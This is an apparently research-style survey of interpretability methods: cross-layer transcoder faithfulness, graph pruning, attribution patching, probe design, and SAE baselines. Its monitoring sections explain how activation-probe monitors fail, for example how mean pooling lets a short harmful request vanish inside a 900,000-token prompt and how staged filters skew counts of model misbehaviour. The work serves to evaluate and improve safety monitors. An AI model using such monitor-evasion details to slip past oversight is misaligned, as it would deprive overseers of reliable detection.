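In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, partly because a CLT merges repeated latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the CLT replaced with latents at layer 1. This merging mainly saves time for the person reading the graph. A CLT has far more decoder weights than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it performed at least as well for the same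 training compute.

In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and then the two groups reinforced each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues warn that if the model works this way too, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism.

### A two-step computation that becomes one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, studied a small model whose steps they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where every input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

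$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

With enough sparsity pressure, a CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them matched the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and each wrote the intermediate values and the final result at once. In the model, $i$ depends on the second-layer neuron, and removing that neuron removes the result, but a reader of this circuit would conclude that the inputs produce $i$ directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model found the second step.

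A simplified count shows why training favours the shortcut. Suppose outputs of zero need no latent. A two-step dictionary has one latent for each of the five neurons. A one-step dictionary has a first-layer latent for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one XOR is true. For example, the latent for $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ fires when $a-b+c-d$ exceeds 3, which happens only on that input, and it writes $e$, $g$ and $i$ by itself.

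| XORs that are true | Number of inputs | Active latents, two steps | Active latents, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 16 | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The outputs are identical, and the one-step version activates 40% fewer latents. It has 12 latents instead of five, but the loss ignores latents that are off. A per-layer transcoder could also memorize the inputs, but it would still need a second-layer latent to write $i$, for an average of 1. (The trained CLT had about two active latents per input, probably because the researchers standardized the outputs, so that zeros also needed reconstructing.)

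With TopK, only the number of active latents matters, so writing to extra layers is free. Ameisen and colleagues used a different penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{j} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{dec,j}\|\,a_j\big)$$

Here $\|W_{dec,j}\|$ is the length of the latent's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. A latent that writes to four layers with length 1 each has a concatenated length of 2, while four separate latents that each write to one layer with length 1 have lengths that add up to 4. Lange and colleagues suggest summing the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors across layers instead. They haven't tested this, but another researcher who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers, possibly because tanh never exceeds 1, which caps the penalty on a latent at $\lambda$ no matter how many layers it writes to.

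Shortcuts require many more latents when there are many possible inputs. With ten XORs instead of two, a two-step dictionary would need 21 latents, while a one-step dictionary would need 1,024 just for the inputs on which all ten are true. A CLT for a language model therefore can't skip every step. I expect it to skip steps mostly on text common enough to justify a latent.

The CLT's circuit is supposed to show how this particular model computes the function. Early readers of the work objected that the circuit is correct because a single layer can compute the function exactly. That is true on the 16 training inputs, but it doesn't show that this model computes the function that way. The one-step version can also give a different output on other inputs. On $(0.8, -0.8, 0.8, -0.8)$, the model computes $e = g = 0.6$ and $i = 0.2$. In the one-step version, the matching latent receives 3.2 instead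 of 4, which gives $i = 0.8$ if the latent writes in proportion to its input.

### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had similar numbers of active latents at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers, while the contribution in per-layer graphs grew steadily with depth.

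CLTs that skip steps would produce both results, but so would CLTs that only merge copies of the same feature. If a feature arises in the first layer and ten later layers only amplify it, a CLT can represent the whole process with one first-layer latent. The two Gemma tools also came from different developers, so they differ in more than whether latents write to later layers.

The per-layer and CLT graphs disagree more specifically about how Gemma completes the MIT license, a standard software license it has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The per-layer graph traced this prediction to latents for forms of "sell" and latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph had no such verb latents and traced the prediction almost directly to individual tokens, as if Gemma had only memorized the text.

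The verb latents also fired outside the license, on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed Gemma's prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented license. This is decent evidence that Gemma responds to the verb direction, and it counts against the CLT's version. It is weaker evidence that CLTs skip steps in general because, as one reader pointed out, this one may have missed a latent. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that the step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder.

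Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined the weights of public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single MLP neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suspect that the cross-layer connections don't match the models' computation, but call the result preliminary. But a real feature that several layers compute together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

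Output quality may not show which transcoder design is right. In the image models studied in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), classification results were very similar whether per-layer or cross-layer transcoders replaced the MLPs.

### Matching outputs through a different mechanism

Per-layer transcoders can misrepresent a computation too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that computes absolute values:

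$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned one latent for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side, as the formula suggests. Olah then replaced 5% of the data with copies of a single point $p$, which has 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional latent that fired on $p$ and wrote all of $p$. The latents for the first three inputs shifted so that they stayed off on $p$, leaving one active latent there instead of three. The layer itself does not treat $p$ specially.

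Such latents form only if a data point repeats and training rewards sparsity. Common texts like the MIT license probably meet both conditions. Language models also memorize common texts, so a latent for such a text could still reflect what the model does.

Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near $p$, raising $x_1$ should raise only $y_1$, but the memorized latent raises $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ together. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

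$$\|J_{MLP} - J_{transcoder}\|_F^2$$

Comparing the two Jacobians in full would take a great deal of compute. Applying both to random vectors and comparing the results takes much less, and gives the same answer on average, up to a constant. The penalty removed the memorized latent, though some other latents remained slightly shifted.

A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because when features share neurons, the Jacobian also contains many small side effects of the overlap, which a transcoder shouldn't copy. But current transcoders are far from perfect. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of it came from latents that copy single neurons, and the other latents alone reached only about 0.05.

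The same penalty, applied layer by layer, should also expose the skipped step in the XOR model. When both XORs are true, the second layer's output $i$ rises with $e$, but a CLT without second-layer latents doesn't respond to $e$ at that layer. The penalty would discourage harmless merging too, because a layer that amplifies a feature also responds to it.

### Pruning a graph to a readable size

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node to add up to 1, which gives a matrix $A$. They then add up the strength of paths of every length:

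$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, a threshold they call arbitrary. On one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while thresholds of 95% and 70% left 236 and 27. The number of steps in a published graph therefore depends partly on the threshold. Pruning is also more likely to remove a step shared by many near-duplicate latents than one carried by a single latent, because each duplicate ranks low in influence.

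*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) measured how much behaviour survives pruning. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. On a scale where 1 is the full model's preference for the right name, the best selection of 50 latents per prompt scored 0.30 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.34 for Gemma 2 2B. With 200 latents, the scores were 0.43 and 0.55. Random selection needed about 4,000 latents to do as well as 100 chosen ones, so the chosen latents clearly matter. But a graph of 50 latents leaves most of the behaviour unexplained, though some of the gap may come from the CLT's own errors.

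The most direct way to choose latents is to replace each one and measure what changes, but the replacements often had no effect. On average, only about 185 latents in Gemma and 255 in Llama made any difference, which Chen and colleagues attribute to redundancy. If two latents carry the same information, replacing either one alone can leave the output unchanged, so both seem useless. In Llama, for instance, a latent for tokens starting with J overlapped with one for "Jacob". Chen and colleagues suggest that the "Jacob" latent may be a backup that arose during the CLT's training, in which case the redundancy would come from the CLT rather than from Llama.

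### Estimating effects from gradients

Chen and colleagues got better results with 100 or more latents by estimating each effect from a gradient. Replacing components one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that testing every combination of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs. A single backward pass, by contrast, gives estimates for all the individual effects. If $M$ is the output score and $\delta$ is the change to a component's activation, the estimate is

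$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M \cdot \delta$$

Attribution patching assumes that the model's output changes linearly with the activation being patched. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the method's error comes from nonlinear processing in the rest of the network. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the estimate for an attention head that detects repeated tokens was 4.4 times too small. This moved the head from 7th place to 27th, so a circuit made of the top 20 heads would have left it out.

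Zhang and Wang's correction adds a term for curvature, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. Correcting only the estimates flagged as unreliable gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. In one Pythia model, however, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and they had to split it into five smaller steps to bring the error down to 18%.

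Knowing each component's exact effect isn't enough to establish a circuit, because the effects may not add. In the XOR model, when $e$ and $g$ are both 1, $i$ is 1. Removing either one lowers $i$ by 1. Removing both also lowers it by only 1, although the separate effects add up to 2. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) likewise warns that accurate estimates for single components don't make a joint circuit faithful.

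Gradient estimates seem more reliable for strong direct connections. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on the strongest edges of SAE-based graphs, and the direction of the effect almost always matched the estimate.

### What the interventions support

There is good evidence that transcoders find some real structure. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test with planted features in which the transcoders' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for SAEs.

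Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs against the original models. When the largest CLT replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a set of fairly difficult prompts. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. When they disturbed both the replacement model and the original, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the errors grew with each further layer. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy over a few layers than over the whole model.

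Some of the case studies are convincing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digit and others handle the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, although the same pattern would predict 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. These results support separate paths for the last digit and the size, though the researchers usually changed groups of latents and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

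Ameisen and colleagues point out that their method nearly guarantees the effect of one latent on the next. The real test is whether later effects in the chain also occur. A circuit can pass that test even if it is missing a step. In the XOR model, suppressing the one-step latent for $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ should bring $i$ to zero, and it does, because the change also removes $e$ and $g$, which the second layer uses to compute $i$.

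To find the missing step, a researcher has to break the connection between the layers, as Lange and colleagues recommend. If the researcher erases $e$ and $g$ after the first layer, the one-step circuit predicts that $i$ stays at 1, but the model gives 0. In a language model, the researcher first has to know which direction to erase, and a per-layer graph of the same prompt is a sensible place to look for candidates.

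## How much of what a probe or monitor reports comes from its size and staging?

Researchers can also get a direction to erase by training a probe to predict a label such as "this request is harmful". A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with a learned direction and adds an offset. A wider probe first passes the activation through a layer of hidden units. A probe's width is its number of hidden units. For a linear probe with many possible labels, the width is the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of directions it can read.

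A narrow probe needs little compute and few labelled examples. For one activation in Qwen3-8B, a linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications and a probe with 256 hidden units takes about a million, both far fewer than the model needs. Developers of monitors save much more by probing only one layer, reducing each text to one score, and sending only suspicious texts to a checker that uses more compute. All of these choices affect what the probe or monitor reports.

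### Too wide and too narrow

Suppose a model stores two facts, $a$ and $b$, along directions at right angles, with 1 for true and −1 for false. A researcher probes for whether exactly one of them is true, which is the XOR from the last section. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, so the concept may look absent. A probe with two hidden units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ and get all four right. But it would do so even if the model never combined $a$ and $b$, because the probe combines them itself.

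*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar case in a model trained to play the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could tell whether a square held a black or a white disc, but linear probes seemed unable to, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. Linear probes succeeded once researchers labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A disc's colour is an XOR-type combination of that label and whose turn it is, so the nonlinear probes may have been computing the colour themselves.

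A narrow probe can also make a concept look simpler than it is. If a model placed the days of the week evenly around a circle, a straight line could separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days. A linear probe for "weekend" would then work perfectly, and its direction would look like a weekend feature. But no straight line could separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, so the weekend probe's success depends as much on the researcher's choice of label as on the model.

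### Control tasks

Even a linear probe can memorize. Cover's theorem, which *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains, gives the share of possible labellings that a flat boundary can fit. With 4,096 dimensions and an offset, a linear probe can generally fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,097 examples. On 8,194 examples, it can generally fit half of all possible labellings. Testing on new examples exposes this memorization unless what the probe memorized also applies to them, as it often does in language because the same words recur.

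Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could gain this way. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing a tag for each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

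$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The wide probe's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo because the same probe learned random tags almost as well. This doesn't prove that it memorized the real ones. The rank-10 probe is better evidence because it did nearly as well on the real tags with much less capacity to memorize. In a second task, predicting which word another word depends on grammatically, the wide probe beat a simpler one by 3.3 points, but its selectivity was −0.7, so the gain could have come from ELMo or from the probe.

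Control tasks can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps them predict both real and random tags.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) applies the same point to control tasks, arguing that random labels don't guarantee that the activations carry no information about the task. Activations identify words, and each word determines its random tag, so control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. On control tasks, the paper's prompt-based probe looked the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

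### Counting bits

Two probes can be equally accurate even if one needed far more examples to get there. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes this effort in the score, which is the number of bits it takes a sender to send the labels to a receiver. Both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels.

In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all $B$ blocks are done. If $q_b(j)$ is the probability that the probe gives to word $j$'s correct label after training on the first $b$ blocks, the total number of bits is

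$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(j)}$$

Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits if the probability was 0.9. The total number of bits is small if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples.

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data, with about 950,000 training words. Sending the tags without a probe would take over 5,000 kilobits. With a wide probe on ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random tags 515, although the accuracies were only 5.6 points apart. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code. The results were stable across ten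 probe settings, so researchers don't have to find the right width first.

A short code shows that a label is easy to read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Intervening on the activations doesn't settle whether the model uses it either, if the tool is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for variables of a hypothesized algorithm inside a network, swapped their values between inputs, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. When they allowed arbitrarily complex maps from activations to variables, they could match almost any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% even with randomly initialised language models, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. As training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map is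 therefore more informative than the score, much as code length is more informative than accuracy.

### Do large models need wide probes?

Recent studies mostly find that making a probe wider improves its performance little. They often measure performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that, with a million labels, using 256 hidden units changed AUROC by −0.001 ± 0.011 across 13 models. Low-rank probes also did about as well as linear ones in 201 of 210 comparisons.

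With few labels, a larger probe can do worse than a linear one and make a property look absent. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) used as few as 565 examples to predict students' misconceptions, and its two-layer probes scored below linear ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), linear probes trained on 300 examples detected social bias in 69 of 72 settings, while probes with a hidden layer detected it in 53.

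In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts in four language models. The choice of test prompts affected F1 scores far more than the probes' width did. On the test set, wider probes scored between 0.05 points lower and 1.2 points higher than linear ones, while the linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower there than on held-out training prompts.

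However, individual results can differ from the average. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe, which multiplies activation entries together, was up to 10% more accurate than a linear one for some models and some categories of harm. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts and found that a two-layer probe beat a linear one by at least 0.03 AUROC on several of them, including toxicity and deference, in Llama and Gemma models. A developer who used only linear probes would underestimate how well these models' activations distinguish toxic text.

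Even when a larger probe scores higher, the researcher still has to rule out shortcuts. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in the text side of CLIP, a model that matches captions with images. A probe with two hidden layers did better than a linear one in CLIP's early layers, with a top score of 0.214. But the same probe scored 0.218 when it received only a list of the caption's words, so the improvement isn't evidence that CLIP had computed the relation.

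Different shortcuts need different controls, and assigning random tags to words is only one of them. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained probes that listed an object's correct colour among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but a control task showed that they were exploiting how common each colour was. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts which activations from a model's written reasoning lead it to the right answer when copied into another run. Early activations work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes still scored higher, by 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

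### One score for a long text

A monitor usually has to produce one output for a text with many tokens, so it combines the tokens' activations or scores, which is called pooling. The most common pooling rules take the mean, the maximum or the last token's value.

The mean hides short signals in long texts. Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags a text if the mean is above 0. A 100-token request in a 200-token text gives a mean of 2, which is clearly flagged. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives

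$$\frac{100 \times 5 - 899{,}900 \times 1}{900{,}000} \approx -0.9993$$

A harmless text would score −1, so the request barely changes the result.

A monitor that scores a text by its highest-scoring token raises more false alarms on longer texts. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold. If these errors are independent, the monitor will flag about 0.01% of harmless texts with 100 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

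*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save compute, the researchers trained most of them only on short texts, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling rule | Missed attacks, short texts | Missed attacks, long texts | False alarms, long texts |
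|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A developer who plotted the share of flagged prompts against their length would get opposite trends from the first and third rows. Neither trend would be good evidence of how often users hide attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected the last rule, which works better because a single odd token has little effect on a ten-token window, while a harmful passage can fill the whole window.

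A probe that took a learned weighted average of Gemini's activations over the whole text missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained on short texts, but only 1.3% when trained on long ones. The activations therefore held enough information to detect most of the attacks that the first probe missed. Training on long texts took 22 times as much compute, so the researchers looked for a better pooling rule.

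No pooling rule is best for every property. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Learned weighted averages and the plain mean worked best, probably because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. Maximum-based rules came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum beat the mean at detecting a model's false statements in all 12 comparisons on short question answering. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got the best results from the last token on environmental topics and from the maximum on social and governance topics.

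A probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in a Llama model, a layer they had picked with an early probe design. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the best layer for detecting true statements was 64–80% of the way through each Qwen model tested, and using it instead of the last layer lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. A probe's failure at one layer therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the model.

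### When a cheap filter chooses the evidence

Probes take so little compute that developers can run them on every text and send only some texts to a language model or a person. Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was very low or very high, and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending on 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. They therefore recommend probes as a first filter, where false alarms only lead to some extra checking.

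Both studies had labels for every test case. In deployment, developers usually learn the correct label only for cases that the filter passes to the second stage.

Suppose a developer monitors a million transcripts, which contain 500 cases each of two kinds of misbehaviour, A and B. The filter flags 2% of the transcripts, including 90% of the A cases and 20% of the B cases. The second stage makes no mistakes.

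| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed by the second stage | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Missed by the filter | 50 | 400 | 450 |

The monitor reports that 82% of the misbehaviour is type A, although the two types are equally common. The ratio of confirmed cases equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the pass rates:

$$\frac{\text{confirmed A}}{\text{confirmed B}} = \frac{500}{500} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 4.5$$

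A better second stage can't correct this, because the missing cases never reach it. Changes over time can mislead too. If the developer improved the filter so that it passed 40% of B cases, the number of confirmed B cases would double even though the model behaved as before.

The developer can estimate how many cases the monitor missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. A sample of 20,000 out of the 980,000 would contain about nine missed cases, eight of them type B. Each sampled transcript represents 49 unflagged ones, so the estimate is about 440 missed cases, close to the true 450. Because chance has a large effect on such a small count, nine is compatible with anything from about 200 to 840 missed cases. The sample would still show that type B is much more common than the monitor suggested. A sample of 2,000 would have a 40% chance of containing no missed cases.

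### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually send patients for a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only if a cheaper test gives a worrying result. If researchers then calculate the cheaper test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) from the verified patients alone, they leave out many of the sick people it missed. In the example above, every confirmed case had passed the filter, so the filter's sensitivity would seem to be 100% instead of 55%.

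A standard correction is the Begg and Greenes method, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies to several screening tests at once. It takes the share of verified patients who are sick, separately for each test result, and assumes the same share among unverified patients with that result. For the monitor, this means applying the rate in the audit, 9 in 20,000, to all 980,000 unflagged transcripts:

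$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{550}{550 + 980{,}000 \times 9/20{,}000} \approx 55\%$$

The correction can also be large in medicine. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examined a breast cancer test that uses cells taken with a thin needle. The test's estimated sensitivity fell from 97% to 86% with this method, and to 87% with multiple imputation, which fills in the missing results several times using a statistical model.

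The method fails if nobody has checked any unflagged transcripts, because there is then no rate to apply. It can also be biased if reviewers choose transcripts that look suspicious. A random audit avoids both problems but mostly turns up harmless transcripts.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a more efficient audit at Pinterest. The system is more likely to sample posts with high risk scores, but gives every post some chance. To keep the estimate unbiased, it weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of being picked, so a post ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. This method would help less with type B if the filter's own score set the chances. The low scores that let B cases get past the filter would also make them rare in the sample, and the few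 that were sampled would have very large weights.

Dobi and colleagues also warn about mistakes by the reviewer, which in their system is a language model. If the reviewer in the example wrongly reported one harmless transcript in 1,000, the audit would produce about 20 false cases along with the nine real ones, and the developer would estimate about 1,420 missed cases instead of 450. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this error on average. If $\theta_L$ is the reported rate, $f$ the reviewer's false-alarm rate and $r$ the share of real cases the reviewer recognizes, the corrected rate is

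$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

For cases this rare, the developer would need to know $f$ very precisely. If $f$ were really 0.0012 and the developer used 0.001, the corrected estimate would still be about 200 cases too high.

A low overall error rate doesn't solve the problem either. *CascadeFilter* (2026) describes a staged document-search system that checks its total error on a random, fully labelled sample before use. This avoids verification bias, but total error can stay low even when a filter misses most rare cases. The 450 missed cases in the example are only 0.045% of all transcripts, and missing all 1,000 would add just 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. For rare misbehaviour, a useful guarantee would have to limit the share of misbehaviour cases missed, separately for each type.

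## Do the usual quality scores tell a trained model from a random one?

The control tasks for probes replaced real labels with random ones. Researchers can check dictionary scores in a similar way, by randomising something that training was supposed to shape. If the score stays high, they can't use it to establish what training achieved.

Suppose 90% of an SAE's latents pass an interpretability test, and 85% still pass when the language model's weights are random. A latent from the trained model is then only 1.06 times as likely to pass as one from the random model (90/85), so passing is very weak evidence that the latent matches something the model learned, though it isn't evidence against this either. If only 10% passed with random weights, a latent from the trained model would be nine times as likely to pass, and passing would be much stronger evidence.

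Heap and colleagues trained SAEs as usual on a randomised language model, which tests whether the scores depend on what the language model learned. Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed part of the SAE at random values and left the language model unchanged, so their experiment tests whether the scores depend on what that part would have learned.

### Randomising the language model

Heap and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

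| Version | What changes | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised, new embeddings | All weights, redrawn at random with the mean and variance of each original matrix | The architecture, the typical size of the weights, and one fixed input vector per token |
| Re-randomised, old embeddings | The same, except for the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output | Also what the model learned about individual tokens |
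| Step 0 | All weights, set back to their values before training | The architecture and one fixed input vector per token |
| Control | Each token's input vector, replaced by new noise every time the token occurs | All the trained weights of the later layers |

The main measure was an interpretability score called fuzzing. A language model is shown a description of a latent and passages with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marks show where the latent fires. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained model and the three randomised versions had similar scores, while the control was near chance. The trained and randomised versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than any of them was to the control. The gap in interpretability between trained and randomised versions was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M.

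The control has trained weights but no consistent token vectors, and it does badly. The randomised versions have consistent token vectors but no trained layers, and they do well. The score therefore seems to depend much more on whether the activations identify the token than on whether the layers learned anything. (The noise is also unlike anything the trained layers normally receive, so the control should be easy to tell apart.)

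Automated descriptions of latents can mislead. For example, a latent from layer 20 of a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B fires most strongly on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description is about people or entities that have authority over something. Someone who read only the description might think that this random model had a concept of authority.

### What the text contributes

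As with the latent for "Tuesday", structure in the text can survive random layers. Heap and colleagues show why for a single random matrix. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions out of many, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. If the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is a mostly empty list of strengths, then

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon, \qquad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying $x$ by a random matrix $W$ changes the directions but not which entries of $z$ are active. If one entry stands for the token "Stark", an SAE could learn a latent for it from either $x$ or $Wx$.

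Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed synthetic data through a small random network with a nonlinear step. The inputs were either sums of about five features out of 512 or plain Gaussian noise. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the sums than the noise, but the difference was small after the data had passed through the network. The random network seems to have given the noise some sparse structure, so part of what an SAE finds may come from the architecture rather than the text or training. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these sources explains more of their results.

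In earlier work, SAEs extracted much more from trained chess models than from random ones. This fits the explanation based on text. A rare word usually has a specific meaning, so a latent that activates on one token is easy to describe. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't have to be rare, and no single input token represents it.

### Measuring abstractness

Since latents from random models tend to fire on single tokens, Heap and colleagues propose measuring how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

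$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

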